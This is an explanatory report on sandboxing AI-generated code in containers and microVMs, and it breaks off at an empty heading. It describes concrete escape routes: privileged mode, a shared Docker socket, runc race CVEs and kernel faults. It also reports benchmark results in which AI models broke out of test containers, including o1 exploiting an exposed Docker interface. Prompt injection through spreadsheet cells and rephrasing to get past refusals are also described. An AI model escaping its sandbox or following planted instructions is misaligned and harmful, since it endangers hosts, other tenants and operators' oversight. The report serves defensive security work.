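# Containers and microVMs as the trust boundary for AI-generated code: sandbox escape and who is responsible for preventing it

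## What a sandbox boundary is and what counts as escape

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. Among the most useful is the ability to run code, which lets the model write a program, run it immediately and continue working with the result. Usually nobody reviews the program first, so developers run it in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what the code can read, change or contact. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the limits to expect: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, control over the settings a program inherits when it starts, and no credentials without an explicit grant. The edge of the sandbox is a trust boundary, the line where a system stops trusting what comes from the other side. Agent sandboxes are commonly containers, which isolate a group of processes within one operating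 system, or microVMs, which are small virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

### From a spreadsheet to a host

Suppose an employee uploads a sales spreadsheet and asks an agent which regions fell behind last quarter. The model only produces text, in this case a Python script that loads the file, groups the rows and prints totals. The agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools, determines where the script runs. It sends the script to a sandbox provider, the company or project that supplies the environment. The provider starts a container or microVM on one of its machines (the host), runs the script there and returns the totals. The framework passes them to the model, which writes the answer. The employer is the deployer because it put the agent into use and chose the framework, provider and settings.

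OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, follows this pattern closely. OpenAI's guide *Sandbox Agents* separates the "harness", which runs the agent loop, calls the model and keeps approvals and run state, from "compute", the sandbox where files change and commands run. The developer names the sandbox provider in each run's configuration, not in the agent's definition, so changing a few lines moves the spreadsheet task from a container on a laptop to a hosted service. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) lists built-in support for seven hosted providers: Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. OpenAI refers developers to each provider's own documentation for the isolation it offers. A deployer can therefore change how the code is isolated without changing anything else about the agent, and may not notice how much the isolation has changed.

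One organisation can hold more than one of the three roles. A developer who runs an agent in a container on a laptop, for example, is both the deployer and the host operator. The position of the boundary also varies. OpenAI recommends keeping the harness outside the sandbox, away from the code that the model writes. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes configurations that put the whole agent program inside the boundary, but it suggests keeping credentials outside. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that many products sandbox only the agent's command-line tools. Scripts that start automatically on certain events and helper programs that the agent launches often run outside the sandbox, so a product described as sandboxed may still have much of its activity unprotected.

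### Why the code is untrusted when the user is honest

The employee in the example wants sales totals and means no harm, but the script can still cause it. The model may overwrite the file it was supposed to read by mistake. It may also do more than anyone requested. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites measured rates of up to 17.1% for benign but out-of-scope actions under realistic prompting. That figure is the top of a range, so it does not describe typical behaviour.

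Even when the user is honest, a dishonest author of the spreadsheet can also put text in a cell that reads as an instruction, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic lists it with model error as a reason agents take unintended actions, although the company designs its models to resist such attacks.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* uses a real case to argue that inspecting each script before it runs and refusing the dangerous ones is not enough. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, examined an internal analytics tool built on PandasAI, a library that turns plain-language questions about a table into Python. PandasAI filtered the generated code for dangerous operations, but the filter allowed certain other libraries without controlling everything they brought with them, so the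 team could bypass it and run its own commands on the machine. The flaw has the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2024-12366. PandasAI's maintainers responded by adding a check in which a language model judges the code, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA considers the added check still open to bypass and the container the structural fix.

Any filter has to predict what a program will do from its text, and a programming language offers endless ways of writing the same operation. NVIDIA also points out that once an approved command starts another program, the application that approved it can no longer see or control what happens, whereas limits set in the operating system apply to every process, however it began. Rashidi's survey also covers ShellSieve, an automated test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile,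 depending on the kind of bypass. Some of these lists were written much more carefully than others, so the range is poor evidence about any particular commercial product, but it is evidence against relying on such a list alone.

NVIDIA concludes that a sandbox is the only reliable boundary, which is a strong claim given that its own guidance elsewhere lists ways sandboxes fail. The defensible part of its argument is that a filter reduces the number of harmful scripts that run, while a sandbox limits the damage from those that still run. Some frameworks rely on the sandbox instead of a filter. Nous Research's *Security*, the documentation for the Hermes Agent framework, says that Hermes skips its usual checks for dangerous commands when it runs in a container or with certain hosted providers, because the container is the security boundary. The page also says that destructive commands inside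 a container cannot harm the host, which is true only while the container has no exploitable fault and the deployer has shared nothing important with it.

An intruder normally has to find a flaw that lets him run code on a machine, and much of conventional defence aims to prevent that. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) points out that the deployer of an agent grants code execution by design, so the open question is whether the code can get out. On a host for agents, anyone who can put text in front of the model may be able to run programs. Flaws that only someone already running programs on the machine can use, which an administrator might otherwise reasonably give low priority, therefore matter more there.

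### Kernel, host, guest and tenant

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. The spreadsheet script can add up numbers on its own, but to open the file, start another program or send data over a network, it has to make a system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. Nearly everything the script can do outside its own memory goes through system calls, so the strength of a sandbox depends heavily on which kernel receives them.

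A standard container has no kernel of its own, so its system calls go to the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own, called the guest kernel ("guest" means whatever runs inside the virtual machine). Anthropic notes that a fault in the guest kernel does not directly compromise the host. However, the software that runs the virtual machine can also have faults. A tenant is a customer who shares a host with other customers and should have no access to their work.

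### Escape and bypass

A sandbox escape occurs when code in a sandbox gains access to the host or another tenant through a fault or unsafe setting in the isolation layer. This is close to standard security usage. The *Escape to Host* entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques includes exposed control channels for container software, flaws that give a process excessive privileges, and escapes from a virtual machine into the software that runs it.

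In a bypass, by contrast, the code reaches something protected through a permitted channel, such as a shared folder or an allowed service, while the isolation engine (the software that enforces the boundary) works as designed. A bypass can do as much damage as an escape, but it needs a different repair, because a kernel update won't close a folder that the deployer chose to share. The distinction is easy to draw in some of the four short cases below and harder in others.

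In the simplest kind of escape, the host's kernel mishandles a system call from a sandboxed script, and the script gains control of the host. The kernel's maintainers write the fix, and whoever operates the host installs it.

Attacks through a writable host folder are harder to classify. Suppose a developer shares a project folder so that the agent can edit files in it, and the generated code leaves a file there that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. This is a bypass, because the isolation engine worked as configured. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested eight attacks of this kind against a command sandbox, and all eight succeeded once the developer ran the planted files. Docker tells users of its agent sandboxes to review changed files before running them, and warns that scripts Git runs automatically do not appear in Git's ordinary list of changes.

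If the deployer instead gives the sandbox write access to the host's system directories, the setting gives sandboxed code control of the host. This counts as an escape, since "unsafe setting in the isolation layer" is a fair description of it. *SideKernel* (2026), a design for sandboxing coding agents on Apple computers, suggests one place to draw the line. On the side facing the host, it aims to protect only the part of the file system that nobody has shared with the sandbox. Reasonable people will disagree about cases between a project folder and a system directory, such as a developer's whole home directory.

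In the third case, a proxy forwards network requests only to approved destinations. The script sends the spreadsheet to one of these, where an outsider can collect it. The isolation engine has not failed, so this too is a bypass. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the approved list, and Docker acknowledges that its default list contains broad wildcards, one of which covers many Google services unrelated to AI. The deployer can shorten the list, and the provider can ship a narrower default.

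Finally, the deployer leaves a cloud access key among the settings the script inherits, the script prints the key, and somebody uses it from another machine. This is again a bypass, and because the sandbox may no longer exist when the damage happens, only revoking the key helps. NVIDIA observes that sandboxed processes often inherit secrets their task does not require. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key to outgoing requests, so that the code never holds it.

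Marchand and colleagues define escape differently in SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can break out of containers. They needed a criterion that a computer could check, so a model succeeds if it reads a particular file on the host, outside the container. The tests exclude escapes from virtual machines, hardware side-channels (leaks through physical effects such as timing) and attempts to persuade human operators. The criterion is clear, but it doesn't capture how a model reached the file. During development, the team found models reaching it in unintended ways, two of which relied on default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine rather than any weakness in the container. The team removed those credentials and began reading transcripts of successful runs.

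At the other extreme, *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, by the security company CrowdStrike, uses "escape" for any of seven kinds of unauthorised behaviour. Compromising the host is only one of them; others include sending data out, stealing credentials, deleting files and overspending on computing. The definition excludes actions that the task permits, so the same network connection can count as an escape in one task but not in another.

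| Case | Escape or bypass | Host-file test of Marchand and colleagues | Usage of CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the host's kernel | Escape | Counts if the code then reads the file | Host compromise |
| Writable host folder | Bypass for a project folder, escape for system directories | Counts if the folder leads to the file | Counts if the change was unauthorised |
| Allowed proxy | Bypass | Does not count | Data exfiltration |
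| Leaked key | Bypass | Does not count unless the key opens the host | Credential theft |

The broad usage suits a team that has to prevent every kind of harm, but it gives little indication of which component failed. It also makes products harder to compare. CrowdStrike states that none of its offensive agents has ever escaped, which is a broader claim than it would be from a provider who counted only escapes to the host. The claim is the company's own, and it gives no count of runs. Even MITRE's usage is not uniform. The version of *Escape to Host* in ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems, includes the example of changing an agent's configuration to switch off safety features or user confirmations.

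Vendors and contest organizers use these definitions to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Rashidi recounts that the rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with prizes for breaking into coding agents, excluded manipulation of a model that crossed no security boundary. Under its *Security trust model*, OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, likewise closes reports of prompt injection that involve no bypass of its policy, authentication or sandbox.

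### One operator or many tenants

Under OpenClaw's policy, each gateway, the program that controls the agents, supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, but not users who might attack each other. By default, an agent that runs unsandboxed with tools on a shared gateway can read every other agent's sessions, including other people's transcripts, and OpenClaw treats this as intended behaviour. Anyone hosting several organisations should give each its own isolated gateway.

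When one operator runs its own agent on its own machine, an attack has to arrive indirectly, through a planted instruction or a model's mistake, and the operator, who chose the settings, bears most of the loss. On a host with many customers, an attacker can open an account and run any code he likes without having to deceive a model, and the victims are other customers who had no part in it. MITRE's *Container Escape* notes that code that reaches the host can go on to manipulate the applications and data in other containers there. A standard container may therefore be a sensible choice for a single operator but a poor one for a shared host. Practice roughly follows this division. Marchand and colleagues report that the largest providers typically use microVMs or a user-space kernel, a program that answers most system calls itself so that few reach the host's kernel, while much open-source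 agent software relies on ordinary containers.

The stakes can still be high with only one operator. A developer's laptop often holds keys to the employer's servers and source code, and NVIDIA recommends virtualization for coding agents there too.

One arrangement fits neither description. Suppose the employer in the spreadsheet example offers the agent to its own clients. To the sandbox provider, the employer is one tenant, and the provider's boundary separates it from the provider's other customers. The employer's application determines whether that boundary also separates the employer's clients from one another. According to OpenAI, a run in the Agents SDK that receives a live sandbox session reuses it instead of creating a new one. If the application passes one client's session to the next, the first client's spreadsheet may still be in the workspace when the second client's script runs,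 even though every component of the sandbox is working correctly.

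## How containers isolate code, and where a shared kernel fails

A Linux container is a combination of separate kernel features that tools such as Docker switch on together. ACM Queue contrasts Linux containers with Solaris Zones and FreeBSD Jails, which are distinct parts of their operating systems built for isolation. The strength of a Linux sandbox therefore depends on every one of those kernel features, and a single setting can switch one off while the container appears to work as before.

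### Starting a container, step by step

Suppose the framework in the spreadsheet example sends its script to Docker on a Linux host. Docker unpacks an image, a package of the files the sandbox will contain (here Python and its libraries), and writes a configuration listing the container's settings. It then starts runc, a small program that does most of the setup. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, usually uses runc too.

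runc begins by creating namespaces and placing a new process in them. Processes on a Linux machine ordinarily share one list of mounted file systems, one series of process numbers and one set of network interfaces. The new process now has its own.

The script also goes into a control group, or cgroup, which limits how much memory and processor time a set of processes can use and how many processes it can start. If the script loads a file too large for its memory limit, the kernel stops the script and the rest of the host keeps running. Cgroups prevent one container from using up the resources that others need, but they don't keep data secret.

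runc next assembles the file system that the script will see. Most of it comes from the image, but the directory /proc comes from the kernel. The "files" in /proc give a view of the kernel's own data, and writing to some of them changes settings for the whole machine. runc makes some of these files read-only and masks others by mounting something harmless on top of them.

The process may still run as root, the administrator's account, which traditionally can do anything on a Unix system. Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, such as loading code into the kernel or changing the system clock. runc drops all but a short list of them, so root inside the container is much weaker than root outside. One capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many administrative operations that Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites it as an example of an excessive privilege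 that may lead to escape.

runc then installs a seccomp filter, a list of rules that the kernel applies to each system call the process makes from then on. Docker's default filter allows the calls that ordinary programs need and refuses many of the rest. The filter can examine a call's number and its simple arguments, but it can't read a file name that the program has stored in memory. It can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but not opening one particular file. Many hosts add AppArmor or SELinux, which can restrict access to particular files, even for root. Not every product keeps the filter: Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, found none in a default self-hosted installation of Daytona.

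Finally, the prepared process loads Python and runs the script. The restrictions also apply to any program the script starts. runc has now finished its work, and the script calls the host's kernel directly, with no other program in between. CRA Guide therefore recommends thinking of containers as sandboxed processes instead of lightweight virtual machines.

### What each namespace hides

Linux has eight kinds of namespace. Each covers one kind of resource, and each leaves something shared.

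| Namespace | What the process has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | A set of mounted file systems, without the host's files | Folders the operator shares, and machine-wide figures in /proc such as total memory |
| Process (PID) | A series of process numbers, with outside processes out of sight | Nothing hidden from the host, which sees every process in the container |
| Network | Interfaces, addresses, ports and firewall rules | Everything the connected network can reach, often including services on the host |
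| Inter-process communication (IPC) | Message queues and some kinds of shared memory | Memory shared through a file that both sides can open |
| Host name (UTS) | A host name | The kernel and its version number |
| User | User and group numbers | The host's files, where the kernel checks the corresponding outside number |
| Cgroup | A view of the control groups that starts at its own | The physical memory and processors behind the limits |
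| Time | An adjustable starting point for clocks that count from start-up | The date and time of day |

Operators can leave any of these out. Docker, for example, does not create a user namespace unless the operator enables it, and many people run containers on the host's network for convenience.

Even with a full set of protections, a container shares the host's kernel, and no setting changes that. Namespaces change what a process sees. When the script opens the spreadsheet, the kernel looks up the file's name in the container's own mounts and finds a different file from the one the host would find under that name, but the same kernel code does the lookup and reading in both cases. That kernel's memory also holds the records of which namespaces a process belongs to and which capabilities it has, so a fault that lets a program alter kernel memory can undo the isolation altogether.

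Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on one server and found that the container product reported the same kernel version as the host, down to the build number, while the other four each reported a different one. They conclude that any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger also applies inside such a container unless the host has been patched against it. That is slightly too strong, since a seccomp filter or a missing capability may block access to a particular flaw. Elsewhere in the study, they warn that code that can reach a kernel feature cannot necessarily exploit it.

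### User namespaces

A user namespace translates user numbers between the container and the host, so root inside the container can be user 100000 on the host, an account that owns nothing there. If the script reaches a host file, the kernel checks its permissions as user 100000 and normally blocks it from changing anything important. Without a user namespace, root in the container has the same user number as root on the host, so ordinary file permissions offer little protection and isolation depends on the dropped capabilities and the other restrictions.

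User namespaces can also expose more of the kernel. On many Linux systems an ordinary user can create one, and the kernel gives its first process a full set of capabilities inside it. These carry no authority over the host's own resources, but they let the user call kernel functions that only an administrator could otherwise reach, such as those for mounting file systems and writing firewall rules. Much of that code was written when only administrators could call it and a fault in it mattered less. Andronchik and Lokhmakov catalogue 14 kernel features and other openings that past attacks have used. They list user namespaces as a separate family and include CVE-2022-0185 among the examples.

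An operator can get most of the benefit of user namespaces while avoiding most of the exposure by having the runtime create one for the container from outside and using a seccomp filter to prevent code inside from creating more. Docker's default filter already blocks code from creating them in containers without CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

Container projects disagree about how much priority user namespaces deserve. According to iVision, a security consultancy, Docker advises running the application as an ordinary user and using a user namespace only if that is impossible, whereas LXC, an older container project, recommends the opposite order. LXC's order may suit agents better because they often install software during a task, which usually requires root inside the container, and a user namespace makes that root account much less dangerous.

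### Unsafe settings

Containers fail because someone configured them unsafely, the runtime set them up wrongly, or the kernel has a fault. Marchand and colleagues instead group the 18 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench by layer: four involve orchestration (the Kubernetes software that manages containers), eight involve the container engine and runtime, and six involve the kernel. Their runtime group includes both unsafe settings and faults in runc. Deployers are better off separating the two, because a software update fixes only the faults.

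Docker's privileged mode is the most clearly unsafe setting. It restores all the capabilities, gives access to the host's devices, and removes the seccomp filter and the masks over /proc. The container still has its own files and process numbers, but code running as root inside it has most of the powers of root on the host.

Sharing Docker's control socket has much the same effect, though less obviously. Programs use the socket to send commands to the Docker service, which normally runs as root. Developers sometimes share it with a container so that an agent can build and start other containers, which gives the agent the service's control over the host. Citing OpenAI's system card for o1, Marchand and colleagues report that during a hacking exercise the model found a Docker control interface exposed by a misconfiguration on the evaluation host and used it to read protected files.

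A writable host folder belongs in the same class when it covers the host's system directories.

No patch exists for any of these settings, because the software is doing what its configuration specifies. Whoever wrote the configuration has to change it, which means the deployer for a container on its own machine or the provider for a hosted service. A platform team can also refuse such settings automatically. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), a proposed design for running agents on Kubernetes, applies Kubernetes's "restricted" security standard to every area that hosts agents or sandboxes. Kubernetes then refuses to start containers that are privileged, use the host's namespaces or mount host folders directly. These failures take the least effort to prevent, and they were among the easiest for AI models to exploit in Marchand and colleagues' tests.

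### Runtime faults: runc in November 2025

A correct configuration does not protect the host if the runtime applies it incorrectly. On 5 November 2025, the runc project disclosed three high-severity vulnerabilities of this kind. According to the release notes for runc 1.3.3, all three allow a full container breakout by bypassing runc's restrictions on writing to files in /proc, each by a different method.

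CVE-2025-31133 is a fault in how runc masks sensitive files. runc did not check that the object it placed over a file was the intended one, and a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of two operations) could make it use another. The fault affected every known version of runc. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), the masks mainly protect the host from a privileged user in a container that has no user namespace. A container that has one depends less on the masks, which is a practical reason to use user namespaces.

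CVE-2025-52565 is a similar race in the way runc mounts the container's console, the device for its text input and output. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Opencontainers/Runc package* lists the project's advisory under a title that mentions a malicious configuration. With CVE-2025-52881, runc could write data meant for one file in /proc to another. OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), a copy of the advisory, describes this flaw as a more sophisticated version of CVE-2019-19921, so the project had fixed a simpler flaw of the same type some years earlier.

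runc 1.3.3 fixes all three. For CVE-2025-31133, the vulnerability database of Go, the programming language in which the project writes runc, also lists 1.2.8 and 1.4.0-rc.3 as fixed versions for users of other release lines. The maintainers prepared the fixes under an embargo, so patches were ready when the public learned of the faults.

CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52881 each have a severity score of 7.3 out of 10 in their advisories, assuming the attacker already has some access to the machine. According to an announcement on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2025), the severity would probably be much higher if assessed for networked systems such as Docker or Kubernetes. A host that accepts code from agents over a network is closer to those systems.

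It is harder to say how exposed a given deployer was. The faults are in how runc prepares a container, so they matter most where an outsider can influence that preparation, for example by supplying the image or the configuration. A deployer that starts every container from its own image with fixed settings gives an attacker much less opportunity to exploit them than a service that lets customers supply their own images and settings.

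The runc maintainers write the fix for faults like these, Docker and the Linux distributors package it, and the host's operator installs it. Installation is fairly easy because runc has finished its part by the time a script is running, so an update applies from the next container and the host needs no restart. Packaging can fail, however. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Ubuntu declined to add the three fixes to its runc package because the change was too intrusive, so operators who install runc from Ubuntu don't get them.

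Another advisory, in 2026, described a flaw that let a malicious image make runc delete files with one particular name on the host, or create certain links there. The damage is limited, and according to GitLab's copy of the advisory, attackers cannot exploit the flaw under Docker because of a step Docker takes beforehand. Whether a given version of runc is vulnerable can therefore depend on the product that uses it.

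### Kernel faults

A kernel fault can let code escape even when the container is configured correctly and its runtime is up to date. Marchand and colleagues' kernel tasks include faults in eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel, and in the page cache, which keeps copies of recently used files in memory. Few scripts need eBPF, so an operator can block it with seccomp without disrupting most scripts. Page-cache faults need a different defence because ordinary file access goes through that code, and a filter that blocked it would also stop the script from opening its spreadsheet.

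Narasimha points out that containers share the host's kernel, so one kernel vulnerability is enough for escape. The code must be able to reach and exploit that vulnerability under its restrictions, but any one that meets this condition will do, so the operator has to keep up with them all. According to Microsoft, a compromised kernel also compromises every container that shares it.

The kernel's maintainers write the patch, a Linux distributor packages it, and the host's operator installs it. Unless the distributor offers live patching, the new kernel takes effect only after a restart, which stops every container on the machine. Operators therefore have a reason to delay kernel patches that they don't have with runc patches. In a hosted service, only the provider can update the kernel. If the discoverer of a fault has kept it secret, there is no patch, and the remaining protection is whatever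 the seccomp filter happens to block.

### How far to trust the boundary

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments, with network access denied by default where possible. The agency also warns that agents may escape by discovering weak settings or vulnerabilities in the controls around them, a warning that covers all three kinds of failure. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace the advice.

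Its earlier guidance on containers, from February 2024, dealt with conventional software. LexisNexis (2024) summarises it as explaining how to build and run images securely and how to ensure they include only trusted software. A deployer can ensure that an image includes only trusted software, but an agent then writes a new, unexamined program inside the container.

Microsoft says that, broadly, it does not consider the kernel a sufficient boundary between hostile tenants. In its guidance for device designers, MITRE explains that engineers generally regard containers as weaker isolation than virtual machines, because an operating system's kernel usually exposes more to attackers than the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Aqua Security quotes Google as saying that a container "isn't a strong security boundary". Microsoft and Google sell stronger forms of isolation,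 and Aqua sells security products for containers, so all three have a commercial interest in this view. Their agreement carries more weight because MITRE, a non-profit organisation, reached the same conclusion.

Containers may still suit some purposes. Microsoft's statement is about hostile tenants, and an employer that runs only its own agent has none. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says containers don't necessarily provide full isolation but do keep tasks apart, and it suggests grouping tasks of equivalent security standing on the same hosts. Google Cloud says the isolation required depends on how sensitive the data is. Northflank, a vendor of stronger sandboxes, says container isolation limits how far damage can spread, and that its strength depends on the mechanisms in place and how they are configured.

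A more direct argument for the container is that an attacker is more likely to steal data through an open network connection, which is far easier than escaping through the kernel. With a single operator, an outsider who wants to escape has to plant an instruction that the model follows, and the resulting code then has to exploit a kernel fault that the operator has not yet patched. NVIDIA's priorities are consistent with this. It classes limits on network access, on writing outside the working folder and on changing configuration files as mandatory, but only recommends adding a separate kernel.

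Narasimha's example configuration illustrates what "hardened" means in practice. The code runs as an ordinary user with every capability dropped, a default seccomp filter and a read-only system directory. It can use one processor and one gibibyte of memory, and has no credentials for the cluster. Narasimha does not think this is enough for generated code, and also runs the code on gVisor, a user-space kernel. The paper reports no measurements, so it cannot show how much risk gVisor removes beyond the other settings.

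For the sales spreadsheet, a container with those settings seems a defensible choice on a patched machine that holds no other secrets. An attacker who escaped would find little beyond the spreadsheet, which the script could already access. The case for the same container is weaker on a developer's laptop, which holds keys to the employer's systems. It also depends on kernel exploits remaining difficult to produce, and an attacker who can plant an instruction in a spreadsheet may be able to have the model write the exploit.

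## How often AI models break out of containers in tests

SandboxEscapeBench is the main measurement of whether a model can produce such an exploit. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released it in March 2026. Marchand and colleagues later revised their paper on the benchmark to add newer models. The strongest of the original models had failed most of the tasks that depend on a software fault, but one of the newer models solved every task at least once.

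### Design of the test

Each of the 18 tasks places a model in a container with a known weakness that the researchers added deliberately. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which acts as the host and holds a file with a secret line of text that the model must submit. The virtual machine also keeps a model that escapes the container cut off from real systems.

Eight of the tasks involve unsafe settings, and the other ten involve software vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2016 to 2024. A host with up-to-date software would have none of those ten vulnerabilities.

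A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5. A 1 meant an obvious unsafe setting that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, and a 5 meant a kernel exploit or similar work that would take an hour or two. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. Each pair of experts gave the same rating on only 9 to 11 tasks, though they never differed by more than two levels, so the ratings are a rough guide.

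Each model was told that it was working for a legitimate security company, that it was inside a container and should get out, and where to find the file. It had a command line and made five separate attempts at each task. In the first round, each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Of the 810 attempts planned across nine models, 803 produced results.

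### First results

GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs overall and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both handled levels 1 and 2 easily and succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, but the team reported no success by any model at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of runs and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Every breakout relied on a weakness that was already public, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*. GPT-5 escaped through one of the page-cache faults in all five of its runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in four, so Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) is too broad in reporting that no model solved the kernel-level exploits.

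At level 3, GPT-5 almost always succeeded on three of the seven tasks and never solved the other four. Its average of 0.40 would have been quite different with another selection of tasks, so it is not the chance of escape from any given container of that difficulty.

Marchand and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.56 for this result. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true success rate. The intervals for a single task with five runs are very wide. Five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.57, and five failures with a rate as high as 0.43. With no successes in n runs, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), so a model would have to fail about 73 times in a row to bring the limit down to 5%. The zeros in the first round are therefore weak evidence that a model could not do a task. The interval for a whole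 level is narrower because it pools the runs, but it treats them as equally difficult and so understates the uncertainty about other containers.

Opus 4.5 has three overall scores, which measure slightly different things. The paper's discussion gives 0.49 and its full table gives 0.52. Both figures fit 44 successes, divided either by the 90 planned runs or by the 84 that the table appears to count, as errors interrupted some runs. The third score, 56%, matches the share of tasks the model solved at least once (10 of 18). One of those ten was a level 5 task, which conflicts with the statement that no model succeeded at that level. During development, Opus 4.5 had found an unintended solution to the same task, using a different kernel fault from the planted one, which may explain the conflict.

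### Tokens, hints and refusals

Each doubling of the token limit raised the average success rate across tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. The researchers estimated this by counting how many runs would still have succeeded if they had been stopped earlier. On a single task, a model may make no progress until it has used a certain number of tokens and then succeed, so failure with a small limit is weak evidence that it would fail with a larger one.

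Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a large number of them. Whether to spend the money on one long attempt or several short ones depends on the weakness. On one task, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that an attempt needs a minimum amount of work. Token use varied widely among the successful runs on another task, which suggests that repeated short attempts would do well there.

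The team also ran the tasks with hints about which weakness to look for. With these hints, Opus 4.5 doubled its success rate on the hard tasks and used far fewer tokens, while GPT-5 scored about the same as before. A published security advisory gives an attacker similar information, which is a reason to patch soon after disclosure.

A low score can reflect refusal rather than inability. GPT-5.2 scored 0.27, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills, but refusals seem at least as likely an explanation. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of the failed runs the team examined, and about 46% of its runs contained wording typical of a refusal. The Claude models in the first round kept trying until they reached the limit. Deployers can't rely on refusals for containment, because an attacker can rephrase the request,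 or have another model write the exploit and plant the finished code.

### Revised results

The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. The table compares them with four models from the first round. Its last three columns add up the paper's results for individual tasks.

| Model | Token limit | Average success (95% interval) | Tasks solved at least once | Success with unsafe settings | Success with software faults |
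|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) | 18 of 18 | 98% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 0.68 (0.57–0.77) | 14 of 18 | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 0.66 (0.55–0.75) | 14 of 18 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 15 of 18 | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 10 of 18 | 100% | 13% |
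| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 0.49 (0.39–0.60) | 9 of 18 | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0.27 (0.19–0.37) | 6 of 18 | 60% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.18 (0.11–0.27) | 4 of 18 | 40% | 0% |

The leading models in the first round could already exploit nearly every unsafe setting, so almost all of the later improvement is on tasks involving software faults. Success on those tasks rose from 10% for GPT-5 to 74% for Mythos Preview. Some of the increase must come from the larger token limit, but how much is unknown because the older models did not run with 100 million tokens. Operators have the same reason to worry either way, since an attacker can buy more tokens as well as choose a better model.

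The newer models also did better at level 5 than at level 4. Mythos Preview succeeded in 13 of 15 runs at level 5 but 3 of 10 at level 4, where the other three newer models in the table never succeeded. The time a human expert needs is evidently a poor predictor of how difficult a task is for a model.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended in a sandbox crash, as did 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failed runs. In half of the Mythos Preview failures, the final breakdown began within the first 16% of the model's turns. These runs count as failures because the model never submitted the secret text, but they don't show that the container would have held if the model could have restarted. The average of 0.84 may therefore understate what the model can do with unlimited restarts.

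A crash can also do harm, even without an escape. Marchand and colleagues identified 75 crashes among the newer models' failures. In 57 of them, the container or the software managing it stopped working. In the other 18, the whole virtual machine stopped working, typically after an attempt to exploit the kernel. On a shared host, a crash of the whole machine would stop every tenant's containers. The operator would be unlikely to miss it, and so would have a chance to intervene before the next attempt.

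### One success in five attempts

Mythos Preview has an average success rate of 84%, and it solved every task at least once. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. On one of the level 4 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in one of five runs. If its true success rate there is 0.2, its chance of at least one success is about 67% in five runs and about 99% in twenty. A task that the model fails four times out of five can therefore count as solved, and an attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly succeed.

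The formula works for a single task but gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over many tasks. Opus 4.5's average success rate of 0.49 would imply a 97% chance of solving any given task within five runs, but the model solved only 56% of the tasks within five runs. It succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and never on others, and more runs help only when the chance of success is above zero.

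The more useful measure depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A customer of a hosted service who can keep opening new sandboxes has as many attempts as the provider allows, so the share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant. Someone who plants an instruction in a spreadsheet may get only one attempt, so the average success rate is a closer estimate. Both figures apply only if the container has a weakness to find.

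### Containers with nothing planted

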